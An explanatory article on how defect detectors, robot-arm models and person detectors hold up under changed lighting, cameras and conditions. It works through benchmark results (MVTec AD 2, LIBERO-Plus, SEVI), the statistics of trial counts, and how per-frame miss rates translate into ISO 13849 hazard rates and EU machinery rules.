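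The high scores also depend on images with plain backgrounds and consistent items and poses. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of MVTec AD that replaces the original backgrounds with random textures. Popular methods scored 1.7 to 16 points lower on this version, and their ranking sometimes changed. On *Kaputt* (2025), a dataset in which the items and their poses vary, detectors of this kind reached an AUROC of at most 56.96 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

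### A harder test: MVTec AD 2

Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, responded to the near-perfect scores with more than 8,000 images of eight new products. The images show transparent vials, overlapping walnuts, shiny cans and extremely small defects, and the test images show each product under at least four lighting conditions.

Liang and Osorio Rivera trained INP-Former on the new dataset too, and its AUROC was 63.39 percent. It therefore put about 37 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.33 percent on the old dataset.

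A setting that helped on the old dataset also hurt performance on the new one. INP-Former summarises the normal appearance of each image in a few feature vectors, called prototypes, and its developers recommend six. On MVTec AD, using six prototypes instead of one cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 80 percent, from 1.63 to 0.33 percent. On MVTec AD 2, the same change raised it from 34.25 to 36.61 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small increase could be chance, but the one-prototype version also located defects better on both hidden test sets.

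Comparisons between the two datasets require the same scoring rule. *AU-PRO* measures how much of each defect a detector covers, averaged over thresholds at which it wrongly flags no more than a set share of normal pixels. Tests on MVTec AD usually set this limit at 30 percent, and tests on MVTec AD 2 at 5 percent. With the 30 percent limit, INP-Former scores 94.95 on MVTec AD and 54.86 on MVTec AD 2. With the 5 percent limit, the same predictions on MVTec AD 2 score 26.67. Comparing 94.95 with 26.67 would overstate the drop by 70 percent.

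### The pixel score and the hidden labels

The annual VAND challenge, a competition for defect detectors, has used MVTec AD 2 since 2025. It ranks entries by a pixel-level F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. Suppose a test set has 100 million pixels, of which 10,000 are defective. A detector flags 9,000 pixels, 6,000 of them defective. Its precision is 67 percent, its recall 60 percent and its F1 score 63 percent. Its accuracy is 99.993 percent, because almost all pixels are normal.

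A detector with an F1 score of 63 percent may miss more or fewer than 37 percent of a plant's bad parts, because the score counts pixels rather than parts. If the detector marks only half of every scratch, the plant can still reject every scratched part. Large defects also dominate the score, as large objects do in the pixel scores for road scenes. A plant also needs to know the share of bad parts it would miss and the share of good parts it would reject.

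Unlike AUROC, F1 requires the developer to fix a threshold in advance. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) set this threshold in *SuperADD* without any defective examples. They hold back an eighth of the good training images, find the distance that 95 percent of their patches fall below, and multiply it by about 1.3 to 1.5.

MVTec publishes the images of its two main test sets but not the labels. Researchers upload their predictions to a server, which returns the score. Withholding the labels imitates a real production line, where nobody knows which defects will occur, and makes it harder to tune a detector to the test. In the 2025 challenge, each account could submit only twice a week, but teams could create several accounts, and the leaderboard had 136 entries after about six weeks.

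The private test set's labels are secret, but a smaller public test set includes labelled images from every lighting condition, according to MVTec. Developers may train only on images of good parts under regular lighting, but they can test their design under the other lighting conditions before they submit. A factory whose lamps fade unexpectedly can't run that test in advance.

### How much changed lighting matters

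The two hidden test sets show the same scenes, but one uses only the training light, while the other draws at random from all lighting conditions. The difference in score therefore measures the effect of lighting alone, although some images in the mixed set still have the training light.

| Method | F1, training light | F1, mixed light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow (baseline) | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
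| EfficientAD (baseline) | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| PatchCore (baseline) | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | 53.81% | 51.43% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026 entry) | 57.42% | 54.35% | 5% |

This is progress under real lighting changes, which the 2024 challenge had only simulated. Heckler-Kram and colleagues attribute it to the 2025 teams' heavy use of altered training images, and Roming and colleagues likewise brighten or darken each training image by up to 20 percent. The entries also differ from the baselines in their networks and image sizes, so we can't tell from the table how much the altered images contributed. A small relative loss also doesn't show by itself that a method works well. PatchCore loses only 8 percent because it finds almost no defects under any lighting.

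Lighting now explains little of the best methods' remaining error. SuperADD would score only 57 percent even if the light never changed, mainly because some defects are so hard to find. Its shortfall from a perfect score was 8 percent smaller than ISVL's in the training light and 6 percent smaller in mixed light. SuperADD also faced stricter rules, because the 2026 challenge required one design for all products, while some 2025 teams had used several.

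The average score is a poor guide to choosing a detector for a plant that makes one product. On fabric, SuperADD scores 88.47 percent under the training lighting and 86.14 percent under mixed lighting. On cans, it drops from 11.59 to 0.38 percent, while ISVL drops from 17.03 to 9.21 percent. On sheet metal, SuperADD scores about 56 percent in both conditions, and RoBiS, the 2025 runner-up, scores about 71 percent. A plant making cans or sheet metal that chose SuperADD for its overall ranking would get a worse detector than one available in 2025.

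### Robot arms: varying one factor at a time

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tests use much the same camera, lighting and arrangement of objects as the training demonstrations, and several models succeed more than 95 percent of the time.

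In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven factors one at a time and tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average success rates across all ten models and the individual rates for three of them. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses an external camera and one on the robot's wrist, and the researchers also tested a version without the wrist camera.

| What changed | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
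|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Background textures | 67.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Layout of objects | 60.9% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Image noise | 50.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 30.5% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |

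Changes in the camera viewpoint and the arm's starting position matter most. When the arm starts in a different position, OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate rises from 2.9 to 62.8 percent. The wrist camera helps a great deal when the viewpoint changes, partly because the researchers moved only the outside camera.

Some of the camera changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. They moved the external camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. A bump might turn a camera by a few degrees but is unlikely to swing it far around the scene. An engineer would need separate results for the small turns, because the average over all camera changes probably overstates the effect of small turns.

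Combined changes did more harm than their separate effects suggest. For example, if new lighting preserved 90 percent of the original successes and image noise preserved 80 percent, independent effects would leave 72 percent when both occurred. In 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often under combined changes than this rule predicts.

### Were the models using the instruction and the image?

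Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other changes did. To test whether this was because the models understand language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks, and only the long tasks showed a large drop.

When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still went for the original object. The model had learned which movement belongs to which scene, so rewording the instruction made little difference. In a factory, such a robot could keep picking the same part after an operator asked for a different one, and a test that only reworded the instructions would not reveal the fault.

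The models did use their cameras, since success dropped to nearly zero when the researchers blacked out all images. With only the outside camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials using the wrist view alone. Extra objects on the table barely affected five of the ten models, but position was again a weakness, and moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is.

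The researchers generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations with changed cameras, lighting and other factors, and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. This reduced its overall failure rate on the final LIBERO-Plus test set from 31.9 to 20.4 percent, a relative reduction of 36 percent. The failure rate after camera changes fell by 84 percent, but the rate after changes in starting position fell by only 11 percent, to 69.7 percent. Because the same software generated the training and test variations, this is evidence only that a plant can prepare a robot for changes it expects.

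### How many trials a physical robot needs

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 simulated tasks, more than most laboratories could run on a real arm. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that physical attempts take time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure may damage something. Many comparisons on real arms therefore use around 50 trials per method.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, or 80 percent. The standard error is

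√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.96 times that on either side, from 69 to 91 percent. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 67 to 89 percent. A second robot that succeeds in 44 of 50 trials may be no better.

To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, a team needs about

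n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials with each model.

| Success rate, old and new | Reduction in failures | Trials with each model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 84% | 20% | 1,443 |
| 60% and 68% | 20% | 561 |
| 80% and 90% | 50% | 196 |
| 60% and 80% | 50% | 79 |

A 50-trial test is therefore too small to detect a 20 percent cut in failures, though it can show that a method has failed badly or improved greatly. At 12 seconds per attempt, the first row of the table would take almost ten hours of robot motion, plus the time to reset the scene after each attempt. Starting both models from the same set of object positions would somewhat reduce the number of trials needed.

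Simulation avoids this burden, but a simulated gain may not occur on the real arm. Checking this requires testing the same models on the same tasks in both settings, with enough physical trials to measure the gain. The LIBERO-Plus results are all simulated, so the 36 percent reduction is still a prediction for real robots.

### SEVI: measuring how far a test is from training

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a safety method on a real robot arm that learns by trial and error to plug a USB connector into a motherboard slot. Before each movement, a network estimates the risk of a safety violation, such as pressing too hard, and how uncertain that estimate is. If either value is too high, a separate recovery program moves the arm to a safer position.

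The researchers trained each method in three sessions of three hours, then ran 50 trials per session. SEVI succeeded in 83 percent of trials, and SQRL, an earlier method that considers only the estimated risk, in 68 percent. With 150 trials each, the difference is about three times its standard error. Unsafe events during training averaged 35 per session with SQRL and 15 with SEVI, a reduction of 57 percent. On two simulated tasks, the reductions were 30 and 13 percent. Because the simulated tasks differed from the physical one, these figures don't show how well simulation predicts physical results.

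Shithil and Liu measured the 57 percent reduction without distribution shift. In separate tests under shift, they added unfamiliar objects, rearranged cables and changed the appearance of the area around the slot, but measured only how well the network predicted unsafe attempts.

| USB task | Unsafe attempts missed | Safe attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SQRL, familiar conditions | 42% | 19% |
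| SEVI, familiar conditions | 18% | 14% |
| SQRL, shifted conditions | 49% | 35% |
| SEVI, shifted conditions | 43% | 9% |

Under the shift, SEVI's average of the two error rates was 38 percent lower than SQRL's. Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. SEVI missed only 12 percent fewer unsafe attempts than SQRL, and its own miss rate was more than double its rate under familiar conditions.

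Few papers report how far their shifted trials are from the training data. Shithil and Liu do, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

M = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of features the network calculates for a trial, μ is their average over familiar trials, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With a single feature, M is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, M is also larger when the combination of features is unusual. Suppose two features normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A trial in which both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of 1.0, but if one is that far above average and the other that far below, the distance is 4.5.

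Familiar USB trials had an average distance of about 1.2, while the shifted ones exceeded 8.5. These values have no meaning outside this experiment. The squared distance M², averaged over the trials used to calculate μ and Σ, equals the number of features. The network's hidden layers have 256 units each, so familiar trials would be near 16 if all the features entered the formula unchanged. Shithil and Liu therefore probably reduced or rescaled the features first.

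A large distance shows that the network's features changed a lot, but a factory will often face a different change from the one tested. M measures only the size of a change, so a brightly coloured toy beside the motherboard and a fading lamp could both give a distance of 8.5 while altering entirely different features. The OOD detectors that Lee and Kang tested lost accuracy on new sources for a similar reason. Distance also doesn't measure how much harder the task becomes. The toy may not affect the task at all, whereas a new supplier's connector that is half a millimetre wider could look almost the same to the camera but jam in the slot.

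A plant could calculate z for images from its own line and check whether they differ from the training images in the same features as the published test trials do. This would help the plant decide which published results are relevant, but it would still need physical trials to find out how often the robot fails.

### Controlling the factory instead of the model

A plant can also prevent many of these shifts. Heckler-Kram and colleagues observe that production lines are generally stable and that most changes have familiar causes, such as ageing lamps, stray light, and shifts in camera angle, focus or product position. Engineers can enclose the inspection station, replace lamps on a schedule, bolt the camera in place and hold each part in a fixture.

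For a robot arm, the benefit could exceed that of a better model. Suppose OpenVLA-OFT's simulated failure rates applied on a real line, and that the camera was out of place in 5 percent of runs and the arm started from an unusual position in another 10 percent. The total failure rate would be

0.85 × 2.9 + 0.05 × 40.3 + 0.10 × 62.8 = 10.8 percent

If the plant fixed the camera and returned the arm to the same position before every run, the rate would fall to 2.9 percent. The model would be unchanged, so this 73 percent reduction would come entirely from removing the difficult conditions. A robotaxi company can remove difficult conditions only by not driving in certain places or weather.

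A production line that accepts only a few parts in fixed positions loses some of the flexibility that makes learned robots attractive. Controlling the setting also leaves some variation, because walnuts and fabric vary even under steady light and people may walk into a robot's work area. Weaknesses can also go unnoticed in a fixed set-up until something changes, as happened on the LIBERO benchmark with models that had memorised positions.

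Plants therefore need to re-test after each new lamp, camera, supplier or software version, and they can do so before production resumes. Staff can keep a box of reference parts, both good and defective, and run them through the inspection line after every change. If the detector catches all of 60 defective parts, its miss rate on parts like these is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Since the parts are the same each time, staff can see which ones the detector has started to miss. They also need to add parts with newly discovered kinds of defects, because the test covers only the kinds already in the box.

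## Detecting people near industrial machines: error rates against safety standards

Fixtures and steady lighting remove much of the variation on a production line, but people still walk into a robot's work area. If a plant relies on a camera to stop the machine when someone enters, safety standards limit how often that stop may fail. These limits apply per hour of operation, whereas benchmarks report errors per image, so engineers need to know how a detector's misses are distributed over time to convert between them.

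### How a safety function gets its target

Engineers call "stop when a person enters" a *safety function*. A sensor detects the person, a logic unit processes the signal, and an actuator such as a brake stops the movement. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, explains how to set the required reliability under ISO 13849, a widely used standard for machine controls. Designers ask whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. A decision tree maps the answers to one of five *performance levels*, from a to e. A fast robot arm that could kill someone, and that workers approach every few minutes, needs level e. If the arm moves slowly enough for them to step aside, level d is sufficient.

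Each level permits a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the machine running when it should stop. A poster from Certifico gives the ranges, and DGUV matches them to the *safety integrity levels* (SIL) of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
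| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | 3 |

A million hours is 114 years of continuous running. According to DGUV, nearly all standards for particular kinds of machine refer to the methods of ISO 13849. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its 2025 revision describes the requirements for safety functions in more detail and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

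A low failure rate alone is not enough to reach a safety integrity level (SIL). *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025), the successor to the DGUV guide, explains that each SIL also restricts the system's architecture and requires protection against systematic faults, which are present from the design stage, such as software errors. The hourly failure rates were developed for random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. A network that misses a worker in an unusual jacket has no broken part, and it will probably miss the same worker again. The miss is therefore a systematic fault, which engineers usually address through careful development and testing rather than by calculating a rate.

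The hourly bands can still serve as a yardstick for how often people would be in danger. In IEC 61508, a safety function that people trigger more than about once a year counts as *high demand*. The automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* equates the dangerous failure rate in this mode with the hazard rate. The reason is that a broken relay stays broken, so the next person to enter is in danger. A learned detector can miss one person and detect the next, so its hazard rate is

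hazards per hour = entries per hour × chance of missing an entry

### Benchmark error beside the permitted rates

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared the error rates of neural networks with such bands. The best image classifiers at the time were wrong more than once in 100 images, even on test images from the same source as their training data. For a system that processes ten images a second, Lohn calculated that even the lowest aviation level, one failure in 1,000 hours, requires an accuracy of 0.99999997. The calculation is

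10⁻³ failures per hour / 36,000 images per hour ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per image

The upper limit of performance level d is a thousand times stricter than the lowest aviation level, at about one error in 36 billion images. Classifiers have improved since 2020 but still fall far short. The large model that identified 99.8 percent of undistorted photographs in the LAION-C study made about 70,000 times as many errors as the lowest aviation level allows. Lohn concludes that poor reliability is a more immediate problem for AI than testing.

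Lohn acknowledges that treating safety levels as failure rates oversimplifies the standards, and that some standards reject such rates for software. The comparison is also weak for person detection because sorting photographs into many classes is a different task from finding a person in front of a fixed camera. More importantly, the calculation counts every misclassified image as a failure, but a machine that misses a person in one frame can often detect them in the next and still stop in time.

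### From missed frames to missed people

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and the layout allows the machine to stop in time if the detector sees a person within one second of their entry. The person is in danger only if the detector misses ten frames in a row. An old detector misses the person in 1 percent of frames, and a new one in 0.8 percent.

If misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, with the old detector and 0.008¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹, with the new one. The new detector reduces this risk by 89 percent, but the risk was already negligible. With four entries an hour, both detectors would be far safer than level e requires.

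Now suppose that every miss has a cause that lasts the whole second, such as glare or unusual clothing. The chance of missing all ten frames is then the same as the chance of missing one, which is 1 in 100 with the old detector and 1 in 125 with the new one. At four entries an hour, the old detector would fail to stop the machine about once every 25 hours and the new one about once every 31. Level d allows at most one failure in a million hours, so the new detector would fail 20 percent less often than the old one but still about 32,000 times as often as level d allows.

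Most detectors probably have both scattered and lasting misses. Let q be the share of entries in which a lasting cause hides the person for the full second, and r the miss rate per frame in the other entries, where misses are independent. Then

misses per frame = q + (1 − q) × r

chance of missing an entry = q + (1 − q) × r¹⁰

The second term is so small that q alone effectively determines the danger.

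| Share of misses with a lasting cause | Entries missed by old detector | Entries missed by new detector | Hazards per hour with old detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 125 | 4 × 10⁻² |

Even if only 1 percent of the misses have a lasting cause, the old detector's failure rate is four times the limit for level a, the weakest level. The detector would reach level d only if fewer than one miss in 40,000 had a lasting cause. How much the errors cluster therefore matters far more here than a 20 percent reduction in their number.

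The new detector's figures assume that scattered and lasting misses both fall by 20 percent. In the row where 1 percent of misses are lasting, an update that removed only scattered misses could cut the total by 20 percent and still leave 1 entry in 10,000 undetected. An update that removed only the lasting misses would practically eliminate the danger, but it would lower the miss rate only from 1 to 0.99 percent, which hardly anyone would report as progress.

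Clustering is also easy to overlook in test data. In the same row, a missed frame is followed by another missed frame 2 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if misses were independent. Extrapolating from such pairs would put the chance of ten consecutive misses at about 5 in 10¹⁸, when it is 1 in 10,000. Developers therefore need to record video of people entering the zone and count the entries that the detector misses completely.

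### Why unfamiliar conditions cluster errors

A network that is no longer being trained gives the same output for the same image, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. When a person looks much like those in the training data, the network usually recognises them with some margin, so a miss may come from a passing pose or a moment of blur and end within a frame or two. If the person is wearing a reflective suit that the training data did not include, a miss caused by the suit may persist because the suit is in every frame. Steam on the lens or low sun through a loading door can also last much longer than a second.

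Familiar conditions can also cause long runs of misses, such as when a pillar hides the person. Engineers can find a pillar when they plan the installation, but a gap in the training data may go unnoticed until the detector misses someone. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect. Footage of a worker stumbling towards a moving arm is an obvious example, and detection matters most in such cases.

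In Lohn's experiment, five networks classified 1,000 ImageNet photographs altered in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered areas, each at ten strengths. Average accuracy usually declined gradually as the alterations became stronger, so a slightly dirty lens should not make a detector fail completely. Small scattered patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area, which is relevant to sparks and flying dust. However, a gradual decline in the average can hide sudden failures on individual photographs, because different photographs may become unrecognisable at different strengths. A small change in light may therefore be enough for a particular worker to go undetected.

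Lohn proposes grading conditions from "in-distribution" to "very far OOD", estimating how often each grade will occur, and setting a required error rate for each. For person detection, that rate should apply to each entry by a person into the monitored area rather than to each video frame.

Direct proof would still require a very large test. At four entries an hour, level d allows the detector to miss at most one entry in 4 million. By the usual statistics for rare events, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 12 million independent entries without a miss, in the same mix of conditions as in the plant.

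### Sharing the load with other safeguards

Safety engineers can reply that a learned detector does not have to meet the target alone. The standards apply to the complete safety function, and Lohn agrees that a system can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose a laser scanner also monitors the zone, and either device can stop the machine. A person is then in danger only if both miss:

chance that both miss = chance that the camera misses × chance that the scanner misses when the camera has missed

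If the camera misses 1 entry in 100, level d requires the scanner to miss fewer than 1 in 40,000 of the entries the camera missed. The camera's 20 percent gain relaxes that limit slightly, to 1 in 32,000.

Engineers usually know the scanner's overall failure rate. To use it in the formula, they have to assume independence, meaning that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the camera has failed than at any other time. Steam, dust or a misaligned mounting could affect both devices. If such a shared cause disables both during one entry in 100,000, it produces 4 × 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour, which corresponds to level a. Improving the camera's performance in clear air would not reduce that rate.

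DGUV describes the standards' points system for measures against *common cause failures*, in which a single cause such as contamination or overheating disables both channels. Designs that rely on redundancy must score at least 65 out of 100 points. Car standards also give only limited credit for a second channel. Lohn notes that two components at level B, the second-lowest of the four automotive levels, can together meet level D, the highest, if they are properly independent. Lohn puts these levels at roughly 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a much smaller improvement than multiplying the two components' failure rates would suggest. Each component must also reach level B by itself, and a camera that misses one person in 100 falls far short of that.

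The engineers' argument is therefore strongest when the other safeguard meets the target alone. A plant could use a certified scanner for the emergency stop and the camera, with its learned detector, to slow the machine earlier. The camera's misses would then reduce comfort and efficiency somewhat, but the scanner would still stop the machine as reliably as the standard requires. The plant loses this protection if it lets the camera overrule the scanner, for example to keep the machine running when the object in the zone is a pallet. If the detector misclassifies a crouching worker as a pallet, the camera cancels the scanner's correct stop signal.

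A second camera with another network is a limited safeguard because networks trained on the same data can fail on the same inputs, as many chest X-ray models did on the same patients. Different training data would help, but glare could still affect both cameras. A scanner that measures distance with its own light does not depend on recognising a person's clothing, so it is less likely to share that weakness.

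Speed limits instead lower the target. In the ISO 13849 decision tree, slowing an arm so that people can get out of the way lowers the required level from e to d. If the arm is also too weak to cause an irreversible injury, level b is enough, which permits 100 times as many failures per hour as e. However, the limit has to apply all the time, because an arm that slows down only when the camera detects someone will still move at full speed near a person the camera misses.

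Machines also have an advantage over cars because they can usually be stopped safely, so a plant can let a novelty detector trigger a stop. But if false stops are frequent, workers may disable the safeguard. DGUV lists such tampering among the foreseeable misuses that designers have to consider.

### European rules for learned detectors

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to a European Parliament summary, the products that a third party must assess include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Hauke and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an officially recognised assessment organisation, before selling such a component.

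It is debatable whether this covers a person detector that developers train once and then freeze. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training, even if learning then stops. Intertek would gain business from this reading, and a manufacturer could reply that a frozen network does not evolve. The answer also matters under the EU's AI Act, which uses compulsory third-party assessment as one criterion for classifying a product's safety component as high-risk.

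The rules for those high-risk components changed when an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the technology concerned. Manufacturers no longer have to directly follow the AI Act's technical requirements for machinery. Instead, the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

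Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show why. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such systems. The final wording covers this forklift because it includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products start on the same date, so the delay is not specific to machinery. EUROGIP adds that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime, but the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

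The amendment does not set a permitted miss rate, but it requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's rules on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. If the logs include the detector's output for each frame, investigators of a forklift accident could find out whether the system missed the person briefly or for the whole time available for braking.
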